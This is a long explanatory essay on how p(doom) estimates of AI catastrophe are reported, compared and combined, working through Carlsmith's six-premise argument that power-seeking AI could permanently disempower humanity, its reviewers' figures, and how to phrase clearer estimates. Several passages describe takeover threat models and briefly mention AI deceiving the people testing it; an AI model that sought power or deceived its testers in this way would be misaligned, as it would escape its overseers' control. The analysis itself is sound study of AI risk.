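On its page, PauseAI warns readers about some of these problems. It defines p(doom) as the probability of "very bad outcomes", gives the collapse of society after a cyberattack as one example, and notes that people use different definitions and often leave out the time period. It also links each percentage to its source. A careful reader can recover much of the missing information, but someone who only looks up a name will see a number without learning which event it refers to.

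An earlier version of PauseAI's page specified that Vitalik Buterin's figure meant AI takeover, but by May 2026 this note was gone too. The general warning that definitions vary doesn't tell readers that Buterin meant takeover, or that Christiano's 50% was conditional on human-level AI.

PauseAI's ranked list makes the estimates look more comparable than they are. It places Amodei's estimate just above the chance of dying from a single pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. That chance is one in six because a revolver usually has six chambers, so calculating it doesn't require expert opinion. The list also ranks machine learning researchers above Buterin's 12%, apparently because it uses the mean of their 2023 answers. Their median of 5–10%, which appears in a note, would have put them below him.

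An estimate can also lose its date, or be given the wrong one, as it is repeated. PauseAI gives years for surveys but not for most individuals, so a reader can't tell which of the individual estimates are older than ChatGPT. A popular table that volunteers edit online has a column for dates, and it lists both of Hinton's figures with labels explaining the difference. But it dates Shane Legg's estimate of 5–50% to May 2025. Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave that range in an interview on LessWrong in May 2011, and the later date seems to be when an editor looked up the page. Growiec and Prettner also quote his range, in the present tense. Someone deferring to the estimate would think Legg had considered modern language models, but he gave it more than a decade before ChatGPT.

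The same table lists Holden Karnofsky at 10–90%. In the 2022 post it cites, Karnofsky assumed that transformative AI would arrive very soon and wrote that he had little sympathy for people who were confident that an AI takeover would or wouldn't happen, meaning those who put the probability above 90% or below 10%. His range describes which opinions he found defensible under that assumption. A reader who takes its midpoint and reports that Karnofsky thinks doom is 50% likely is attributing to him an estimate he didn't give.

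A list can avoid most of these problems by recording what each person was asked. The AI Impacts collection gives the year, event and source for each estimate. It lists Joe Carlsmith at more than 10% and Nate Soares, of MIRI, at 77%, both for an existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced AI that can plan and act strategically. Readers can therefore see that the two disagree about the same event. A list with one number per person would have to omit one of Toby Ord's two entries, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 and 20% for humanity failing to survive in charge of its future if something more intelligent than us is created this century.

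## Is there reasoning behind the numbers that an outsider can check?

Even an accurately reported estimate may be a guess. A few people have published the reasoning behind their estimates, so an outsider can check the arithmetic, read the argument for each step and see which steps other people reject. But the probabilities in these calculations are still personal judgements. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't act on them.

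### Three ways to convince a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would believe them without evidence. They suspect people demand less evidence for probabilities about AI because most probabilities we encounter, such as those insurers use, come from a method that works. They know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right.

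One way to justify a probability is by induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who make up a reference class. Someone has to choose the class, but for drivers the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For human extinction from AI, the reference classes people have proposed include extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it. One rough attempt to use reference classes found that AI might be expected to control from 5% to 60% of the resources people now control, depending on the class.

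A probability can also be deduced from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any that people have seen hit, because they know from thousands of small impacts how frequency falls with size, and they can use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers estimate how much computation advanced AI will need by comparing it with the brain, but this comparison can't show whether people will keep control. Others have tried to prove that artificial agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such proofs. Even if a proof were sound, someone would still have to guess how likely engineers are to overcome the tendency.

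That leaves subjective judgement, which a forecaster can ask others to trust because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with a rival who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The rival would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that showing the rival is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

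These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the more sensitive rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%. But nobody has 1,000 resolved questions about rare AI disasters, so the objection still holds in practice.

### Why governments owe an explanation

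A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability has to explain that probability, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't, because anybody can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Much of the burden would fall on the people who benefit from those models, and hearing that several experts said 10% wouldn't give them a reason to accept it.

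They don't object to academics or companies forecasting extinction, or in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They also want governments to act on existential risk, as long as the policies would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. When they reissued the essay in autumn 2026, they added a preface explaining that they wanted policymakers to recognise that the figures don't come from a validated method. They weren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or asking AI safety advocates to stop using probabilities.

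### Can anyone avoid estimating the odds?

One reply is that nobody can make decisions about AI without some view of the odds. Carlsmith writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that our actions will often express "bets" about the future even if we never make a forecast. A government that waits is betting that waiting is safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a bet when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay pointed out that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

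Another reply is that words such as "unlikely" only hide the numbers. Carlsmith gives probabilities because he thinks they communicate his views better than "significant risk" would, and make it easier for people to disagree with him productively. Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers also communicate badly. Their example is Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They consider that about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. But the example also supports Carlsmith, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, they might never have noticed how much her view differed from theirs.

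Imprecise judgements can also be informative. A person who can't choose between 2% and 20% may still have good reasons to reject one in a million. A doctor who gives a vague prognosis has such reasons because she has treated similar patients. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has comparable experience of AI catastrophe, and pointing out that imprecise judgements can be informative doesn't show that anyone does.

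These are good defences of having a p(doom), but they don't fully answer the objection about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that waiting is a bet and still put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. A better reply is that a company building dangerous AI also imposes a risk of death on people who could reasonably refuse it, so allowing the company to continue would need a justification too. But how strong that justification must be depends on the size of the risk, so a government can't use the liberal principle to decide what to do until somebody has made at least a rough estimate.

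A government can't choose a policy from an accurate p(doom) alone, because it also needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. Another reader of the essay compared AI with asteroids and climate change. We can estimate the danger from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and future warming assuming nobody tries to cut emissions. It is harder to imagine AI companies making no effort to control their systems, since customers want products that follow instructions. Without a baseline, a reader can't tell how much safety work a forecaster assumed when giving a p(doom), or how much a new law would add.

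None of the replies gives a listener a reason to defer. Narayanan and Kapoor write that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". If they are right, a newcomer has no reason to replace her own estimate of 5% with a forecaster's 10%. She would have a reason if she could examine how the forecaster reached 10% and found the reasoning better than hers, although she would then be partly persuaded rather than simply deferring. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their evidence and methods.

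### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith did this in April 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy. His report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The systems also make plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. He broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

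1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
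6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all the premises.

A reader can check his reasons as well as his arithmetic. He gives the second premise only 80% because specialised systems that don't plan might do most jobs well enough. He gives the fifth only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from humanity losing power. Someone who has studied either subject can dispute the corresponding number without disputing the others.

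The inputs are still subjective, so the calculation doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. Carlsmith acknowledges that the inputs are unstable. He gets about 1% with low values for every premise and about 40% with high values. His central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the six probabilities in the report still multiply to 5%. He could have reached 10% by doubling the third premise to 80%, which would mean he had become much more pessimistic about making AI safe. He could also have reached it by raising both the third and the fifth from 40% to 60%. An AI safety researcher couldn't tell from the new total whether her work had become more urgent.

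### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviewers let it publish their reviews, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). Six gave 2% or less, and the other six gave 3.5% or more. Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to collect estimates from superforecasters. Twenty-one of them first worked alone and then discussed the questions as a team, with others joining in.

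The table compares Carlsmith's original values with those of two reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and the forecaster Eli Lifland, and with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Lifland | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
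| 4. Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 30% | 80% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 1% |

Lifland's overall estimate is about 74 times Garfinkel's, though they never differ by more than a factor of five on any single premise. The overall gap is so large because their moderate disagreements all go in the same direction and multiply together. If Garfinkel adopted Lifland's probability for the third premise, where they differ most, his overall estimate would rise only to 2%.

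The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Most of them expected AI to become powerful but thought people would contain the damage, which their 1% estimate alone doesn't show. Carlsmith wrote that their reviews had changed his mind only slightly. He hadn't found the written arguments very persuasive, was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters about distant events, and had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was.

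Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. If he had given each 10%, his estimate would have been about 2,000 times higher, though still only 0.04%. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one reader laughed at his figure. Another replied that very low probabilities are fine in principle, but wondered whether people should hesitate more over a very low probability for one step than over a very high one. There is a mathematical reason to do so, because one tiny factor can bring the whole product close to zero, while a factor near 100% barely changes it.

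### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

Someone who gives six premises 80% each gets a product of 26%, and someone who gives them 90% each gets 53%. A person could therefore find every premise very likely and still conclude that catastrophe is only slightly more likely than not. This can lead to a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith acknowledges the danger and describes three ways the mistake can happen.

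People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. By the fifth premise, AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage despite efforts to prevent it. A reader who pictures today's governments dealing with today's AI will underestimate the probability that they fail. People may also be reluctant to give any premise 95% or more, in which case every extra premise lowers the answer. And catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if a researcher builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, seems to have allowed for such problems. His six values multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

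*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) calls Carlsmith's 5% much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring six conditions to hold together, while Soares lists several conditions and thinks any one of them could cause it. On Soares's view, survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Suppose there are six conditions, each 80% likely given the ones before, so the probability that all six hold is 26%. Then p(doom) is 26% if catastrophe requires all six, and 74% if survival does.

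Lifland's *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related criticism. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. Suppose twenty companies each have a 95% chance of avoiding a disastrous mistake, independently of one another. The chance that all of them avoid it is only 36%. A reader who pictured one careful company would put the risk at 5% instead of 64%. (Real companies copy each other's methods, so their failures wouldn't be independent and the true difference would be smaller.)

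Carlsmith answered that estimating the chance of a good future would be too broad a task, because he would also have to consider misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that his report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system.

Some outcomes need many conditions to hold, and his general defence of using several premises is that a single question can hide how many. Good forecasters commonly split questions up in this way. One of them, discussing the report, explained that people tend to overestimate the chance of a dramatic event, such as a war after a border incident, until they consider each step that would lead to it.

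Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because he already knew his answer to the longer version and was trying to be consistent. When Good Judgment asked its superforecasters a more direct question, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of AGI would cause human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. They gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by then. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than double their 1% for Carlsmith's argument, but the later deadline could easily explain the difference. A better test would be to randomly assign forecasters who had never seen the argument to versions with one, three or six premises and otherwise identical wording.

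### Asking a different specialist about each premise

Lewis's suggestion that a newcomer defer separately on each question behind p(doom) seems to suit Carlsmith's report well. The newcomer could ask AI forecasters about the first premise, economists about the second and safety researchers about the third. People who study wars and disasters might know most about the fifth. The sixth is largely a moral question, so a good forecasting record doesn't qualify someone to answer it. But replacing Carlsmith's 95% for that premise with the superforecasters' 40% would cut the final probability by more than half.

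The newcomer would have to ask each specialist for a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. Suppose a security specialist agrees with Carlsmith that the first three premises have a 21% chance of all being true. The newcomer asks her how likely AI systems are to do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and she says 5%. If the specialist thinks this could happen only if the first three premises were true, her 5% already accounts for the 79% chance that they aren't all true. The newcomer needs to divide 5% by 21%, which gives about 24%. If she multiplies 21% by 5% instead, she gets about 1% for something the specialist thinks is 5% likely.

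The specialists should also know why the earlier premises came true. If building safe systems is hard because AI can deceive the people testing it, there may be few warnings before a disaster. If it is hard because companies rush, a frightening accident could make them slow down. A specialist on disasters would give different answers in these two cases, so she needs the safety researcher's reasons as well as the number.

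The evidence for each premise may come from research on a slightly different question. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a set of narrower claims, but says the two aren't identical. One of the narrower claims is that some capable AI systems with the wrong goals will seek power. A newcomer who thinks it will be easy to give AI the right goals could fully accept this claim and still reject Carlsmith's third premise.

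Averaging the answers on each premise before multiplying causes a further problem. Suppose one expert gives 90% to each of two premises and another gives 10% to each. Their overall answers are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the newcomer averages the premises first, she gets 50% for each and 25% overall. Her figure is lower because it ignores that the expert who finds one premise likely also finds the other likely.

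The superforecasters' medians show that this can matter in practice, and that the error can go in either direction. In May 2023, the medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.2%, a fifth of the median overall estimate. In 2022, when the superforecasters worked alone, their medians multiplied to about 0.9%, three times the overall median of 0.3%. To find out what a group thinks of the whole argument, one should work out each member's answer first and then combine the results.

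It is safer to start with one person's complete set of probabilities and change one only when there is good reason to trust someone else's figure for that premise. A newcomer who uses Carlsmith's original values but takes the superforecasters' 80% for the first premise would get an overall probability of 6.3%. She should then ask whether the reason for the change also affects the later premises, since there would be less time to make the systems safe if they arrived sooner.

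### The p(doom) of 2.76%

In June 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum published a worked estimate that includes deference as an explicit step. He had recently debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, who lists eleven claims and maintains that anyone who rejects the case for doom must accept at least one of them. The writer assigned probabilities to most of these claims, such as 15% to AGI not arriving by 2040 and 20% to people finding a way to make superintelligent AI do what they want. He then combined the claims in a flowchart and got a p(doom) of 30.63%.

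He then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters aren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials behave as though they aren't either. The result was 2.76%.

His arithmetic contains a mistake that a reader can correct. He multiplied the probability by what he called Bayes factors, but these are likelihood ratios, so they should multiply the odds. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying by all three factors gives odds of 0.04 to 1, or a p(doom) of 3.8%.

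The factor of 0.2 has a larger problem. The writer took the superforecasters' view from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* explains that the organisers recruited two groups that disagreed strongly, so the sceptics weren't a fair sample of superforecasters. Several commenters on the post also discussed what the 0.12% meant. It covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left ten million people alive in a rich world wouldn't count.

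He probably also counted some evidence twice. He had already lowered his estimate because past predictions of doom had failed, and the sceptics were unworried partly because they assume the world changes slowly. Another commenter, who worked in government, thought he had greatly overestimated what senior officials know about AI and advised him not to count their views as evidence. Without the factor of 0.6, the corrected estimate would rise from 3.8% to 6%.

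The writer admitted that he had expected an answer between 1% and 5% before he began, and that readers should be suspicious when the evidence supports what someone already believed. Most of the reduction in his p(doom) came from deferring to superforecasters, developers and officials. Without those factors, it would be 25%, which is closer to his independent impression.

The forum writer listed his factors separately, so a reader can remove any she has already counted. She can't do this with Carlsmith's report, because he "hazily" mixed his doubts about his own social circle, and about detailed predictions in general, into all six probabilities. A newcomer who likes the forum writer's reasoning but has already lowered her own estimate because of the superforecasters should leave out his factor of 0.2 and combine the resulting 17% with her estimate.

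## What would a clearer report of p(doom) say?

The forum writer needed a whole post to explain his 2.76%. Most people have about half a minute to answer when a friend or an interviewer asks for their p(doom), so a clearer answer can't be much longer than that. Some critics would leave out the number.

### Should people give a number at all?

Yudkowsky is one of those critics, though some people assume he invented the term. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he recalls telling people for two decades to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, he writes, they started trading p(doom)s instead. He makes five objections.

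Yudkowsky wants to know how likely doom is given a particular course of action, which a bare p(doom) doesn't specify. He also points out that two people can give the same number while having wildly different ideas of how AI will develop. A speaker can fix both problems by adding a sentence or two.

Yudkowsky also avoids forcing rough intuitions into numbers because he thinks it may damage a person's thinking. As early as 2008 he advised against producing numerical probabilities by non-numerical methods. But mistakes can be easier to notice in numbers than in words. A woman might say that an AI takeover is "quite unlikely" and that extinction caused by a takeover is "a serious risk" without noticing any tension. If she had to write down 5% and 10%, she would see that the second figure can't be larger than the first. One commenter, who values numbers partly for such checks, had never seen Yudkowsky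 defend his view at length.

He also objects that most people lack the basic forecasting training they would need to give a meaningful number. That is true, but they don't communicate any better in words. In 1961 an adviser wrote that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. He later said he had meant about 25%, but President Kennedy took him to be more hopeful. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, yet readers tend to think it means 65% to 75%.

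Yudkowsky's last objection is that people use p(doom) like an astrological sign, to show what sort of person they are. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King similarly complains that people who worry about AI celebrate when somebody powerful uses the term, while their opponents dismiss the number as made up. He would describe the exact event to listeners who understand probability, and tell everyone else something like "It's risky." A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread noticed that people with a high p(doom) often advise ignoring anyone with a low one, and vice versa. If people took that advice, the two camps could come to disagree more without either learning anything new, even if they worded their estimates more carefully.

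Yudkowsky would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" If someone answers that a treaty must ban training any AI system above a certain size, we learn much more about how they see the danger than we would from "60%". Talking about policies can also reveal agreement. One reader was getting nowhere in an argument about free speech until he suggested specific rules for social media, and the two men quickly agreed.

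Other readers found the question hard to understand. It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, which could be American regulators, the United Nations or the heads of the AI companies. If several policies would each work, none of them is necessary. Since no policy would reduce the risk to zero, people can't answer without knowing whether a remaining risk of 10% counts as preventing extinction. A defender of the question compared it to asking how to fix a door, which nobody answers by saying that a new hinge has only a certain probability of working. Another reader replied that predicting the future is far harder than fixing doors, and imagined asking people in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France within 50 years.

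The critics are right that Yudkowsky's question doesn't remove the need for p(doom), because anyone who answers it has to decide how much risk is acceptable. It is also harder to answer on the spot, but it would be a good question to ask after someone has given a number.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has refused to give a p(doom). He told an interviewer that he wasn't very sure of his answer, and that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are. This is honest, but listeners who don't get a number will probably guess. One LessWrong commenter describes AI safety researchers who are so cheerful that people take them for optimists, although some of them think we are most likely doomed. If you ask how high the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. The commenter finds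 that asking for their p(doom) usually gets a clear answer, even from people who first complain about the term.

### Is p(doom) fatalistic?

The LessWrong writer who described the jar of beans calls p(doom) a dumb meme, partly because he thinks it makes people fatalistic. People can decide what to do about AI, unlike spectators at a match, who can only forecast the result. He imagines telling his wife that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She might take this to mean he doesn't believe in the marriage and reply with 14%, which would worry him in turn. Eventually, their forecasts could help to cause a divorce. Similarly, when the head of an AI company predicts that its rivals won't slow down, the rivals may conclude that the company doesn't intend to slow down either.

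A low p(doom) can mislead people too. The writer has met people whose figure is low because they think rushing ahead would be so dangerous that humanity is bound to slow down. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 95% chance that governments will act in time. She puts the risk at 2% if they do and 60% if they don't, so her p(doom) is about 5%. A minister who hears only "5%" may decide there is no need to act, which is the opposite of what she believes.

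Several readers replied that forecasting an outcome doesn't stop anyone from trying to change it. For example, the captain of a school football team playing against professionals should try hard to win while expecting to lose. Another reader calculated that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst choices, so he could forecast it much as a spectator would. The writer answered that countries and companies are made up of people who each think this way.

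The charge of fatalism is more serious for a president than for a newcomer at a party, since a president's forecast can change what other governments do. But the woman in the example can avoid misleading either of them by giving the 2% and the 60% along with her 5%, and a president could do the same.

### The case for keeping it

Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his podcast for a p(doom), concedes that arguing about 30% versus 70% would waste time. However, more than a third of his guests either question whether such a probability makes sense or give a figure far below 10% or far above 90%. He thinks the answer gives him about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question, but that it is the most useful bit to have at the start of a conversation. In one of his debates, the physicist Max Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball put his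 below 0.1%. Their odds differed by a factor of about 9,000, and Shapira thinks this is a good explanation of their disagreement about policy. But people's views on policy could also influence their estimates, since someone who dislikes regulation has a motive to believe that the risk is low.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that p(doom) is vague, but defended it as catchy enough to get people thinking about a danger they would otherwise ignore. The jar-of-beans writer replied that people could use a better meme. He named several that have spread, including METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete, but that chart doesn't show whether AI will kill us.

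Even *In partial defence of p(doom)* doesn't recommend teaching the term to people who have never heard it. Its author worries that when everyone can see which figures are normal, people may be unwilling to hold or share an unusual one, which would make the community's estimates less independent. The author would still ask people directly how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction.

Most of these objections are to a number on its own, so speakers can meet them by adding to it.

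### What to add

A clearer report would, above all, state the event and the period, because listeners will otherwise assume their own. One commenter has seen people give a p(doom) of around 45% when they put extinction at 20% and an AI takeover at 50%. A listener who took the 45% to mean extinction would think these people considered it more than twice as likely as they do.

Speakers should also say what they are assuming. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends separating the overall risk from the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. Speakers who give the same overall figure, like the two people who both gave 8% for extinction, may disagree about the conditional one. A listener needs the conditional figure to know what to believe if a company announces that it is about to build superintelligence.

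A commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional figure may be far too high as a forecast, but people will quote it as one anyway. That is a good reason to give the overall figure before the conditional one.

Speakers should also give both their independent impression and their all-things-considered estimate when the two differ. A listener who is combining several people's opinions needs the impression, and one who only wants the speaker's best guess needs the estimate. Speakers should say whom they deferred to and how much this changed their number. A sentence such as "I was at 40%, and I came down to 25% because of the superforecasters" is enough.

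Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers three model answers. In one, the speaker has spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept all of its assumptions. A listener who has already counted Cotra's forecast can infer that this one is partly new. In another, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most, so that listener has nothing new to count. The last is "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to". It may be the most useful of the three, because it shows people that they don't need to have a number. Clarke also recommends asking other people how they reached theirs.

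### How firmly do they hold it?

People often express uncertainty by being vague, saying "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely" instead of 37%. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that this loses information. He would report the 37% and add how resilient it is, meaning how much he expects it would change if he learned or thought more. For instance, he might say that another hour's thought could move it up or down by a factor of two.

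Two people can give the same probability with very different resilience. Someone who tosses an ordinary coin is 50% confident that it will land heads, and more research would barely change that. Someone who hears the name of an unfamiliar, faraway town may also be 50% confident that it is morning there, but looking it up would take them to nearly 0% or 100%. A p(doom) of 50% from someone who has studied AI for ten years may be more resilient than one from someone who heard about the risk yesterday. Even so, Christiano, who has studied the risk for years, warned that his answer could range from 33% to 66% on different days.

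Lewis also suggests predicting what a better forecaster would say. A person could put the chance of a famine at 12% and add that they are 95% confident the superforecasters' median would be between 0% and 45%. This is particularly useful for p(doom), because researchers can check the prediction by asking superforecasters for their median, without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. If someone expects further study to change their estimate by a factor of two, researchers can also ask them to study the subject for a month and see how far the estimate moves.

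Many people give a range instead, such as 10% to 35%. They should explain what the range covers. It might cover the figures they can't choose between today, the figures they might reach after a month's study, or the answers they have heard from people they respect. These ranges can be very different. For example, someone who has heard estimates from 1% to 90% may still be fairly sure that a month's reading would leave them near 20%.

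Some evidence suggests that fine distinctions between probabilities are informative. Lewis cites research finding that rounding forecasts to one of seven levels made even mediocre forecasters significantly less accurate, although typical forecasters lost only about 1%. Superforecasters lost accuracy when researchers rounded their answers to the nearest 10%. But the researchers could measure this only because they knew how the events had turned out. It is unknown whether anyone can usefully distinguish a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe from a 12% chance.

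One reader worried that precise estimates make the speaker sound like an expert. If he told a man in a pub that there was a 12.4% chance of famine in Sudan, the man would assume he had studied the country, whereas "10%" would sound like a guess. Saying how resilient the estimate is should correct this impression, but the man may remember the 12.4% and forget the rest. For p(doom), people can avoid the problem by saying 10% or 20% in conversation and keeping the decimal places for calculations, where rounding too early can noticeably change the result.

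### What has changed their mind?

One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread suggested asking, "Don't tell me what it is. What would change your p(doom)?" People who report a p(doom) can name something that would raise or lower their estimate, or something that already has.

The jar-of-beans writer illustrates this with an imaginary pessimist called Gloomer, who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, only because he has a gloomy temperament. He then learns about a promising method for making AI safe. It solves only part of the problem, and he doubts that anyone will solve the rest in time, but his odds fall to 9 to 1. His p(doom) has dropped only from 99% to 90%, but his odds are 11 times lower, so by his own account the new evidence favours survival with a likelihood ratio of 11 to 1.

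Suppose a newcomer with a p(doom) of 20% asks Gloomer for his. If she hears "90%" and averages it with her own, she ends at 55%. If she instead asks what has changed his mind, learns about the new method and agrees with him about how much it matters, she divides her odds of 1 to 4 by 11 and gets 1 to 44, a p(doom) of about 2%. Averaging would have made her much more worried, even though the only evidence Gloomer has is reassuring.

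The newcomer should divide her odds by the full 11 only if she hadn't already heard of the method and agrees with Gloomer about what it implies. His ratio of 11 means he thinks people were 11 times as likely to discover such a method if humanity is going to survive as if it isn't. If she expects AI companies to ignore the method because it is expensive, she might think the discovery almost equally likely either way and hardly change her odds. If she can't judge this herself and uses Gloomer's 11, she is still deferring to him, but about one discovery, which she could ask a specialist to assess, rather than about the whole future of AI.

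Real people would struggle to report their updates as neatly as Gloomer does. Someone who has read about AI for ten years won't remember their first estimate or how much each argument changed it. But they can still name one or two things that recently changed their estimate, and say whether each raised or lowered it.

### A rewritten answer

Take the researcher whose p(doom) of 20% combined a 5% chance of extinction with a 15% chance of permanently losing control. She usually says:

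> My p(doom) is 20%.

With about 60 words, she could say:

> I think there's a 5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, and a 15% chance that we survive but permanently lose control. These figures account for likely regulation and the chance that AGI never arrives. Based on my own reading, I'd say 30% for the two outcomes combined, but I averaged that with surveyed researchers' 10%. After a month's study, I might move to 10% or 35%. Better tools for detecting deceptive AI would lower my estimate.

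If she had time for only one sentence, she could say:

> I think there's about a 20% chance that AI kills us all or permanently takes control by 2100, though I'd have said 30% before I looked at the surveys.

Someone with no view of their own could say:

> I haven't worked out my own estimate. I'm going by a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, whose median was 10% for extinction or something similarly bad, so my answer shouldn't count as another opinion.

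These answers and their numbers are invented, but they show how a clearer report helps a listener. Suppose a newcomer's own impression is 20%, and she wants to average it with the survey's 10% and the researcher's view. If she uses the researcher's 20%, she gets 17%, but she counts the survey twice, because the researcher has already averaged it in. The longer answers let her use the researcher's own impression of 30% instead, which gives her 20%. She also knows to leave the last speaker out of her average.

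In the one-sentence version, the researcher keeps the event, the deadline and her independent impression, because a listener can't reconstruct them. She leaves out the range and what would change her mind, because an interested listener can ask about them.

### How much precision does a decision need?

Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%. The measure costs 0.1% of everything that such a catastrophe would destroy. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the measure is worth its cost when

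0.1 × p > 0.001

which means when p is greater than 1%.

| p(doom) | Expected benefit, as a share of what is at stake | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | No |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Breaks even |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% | Yes |

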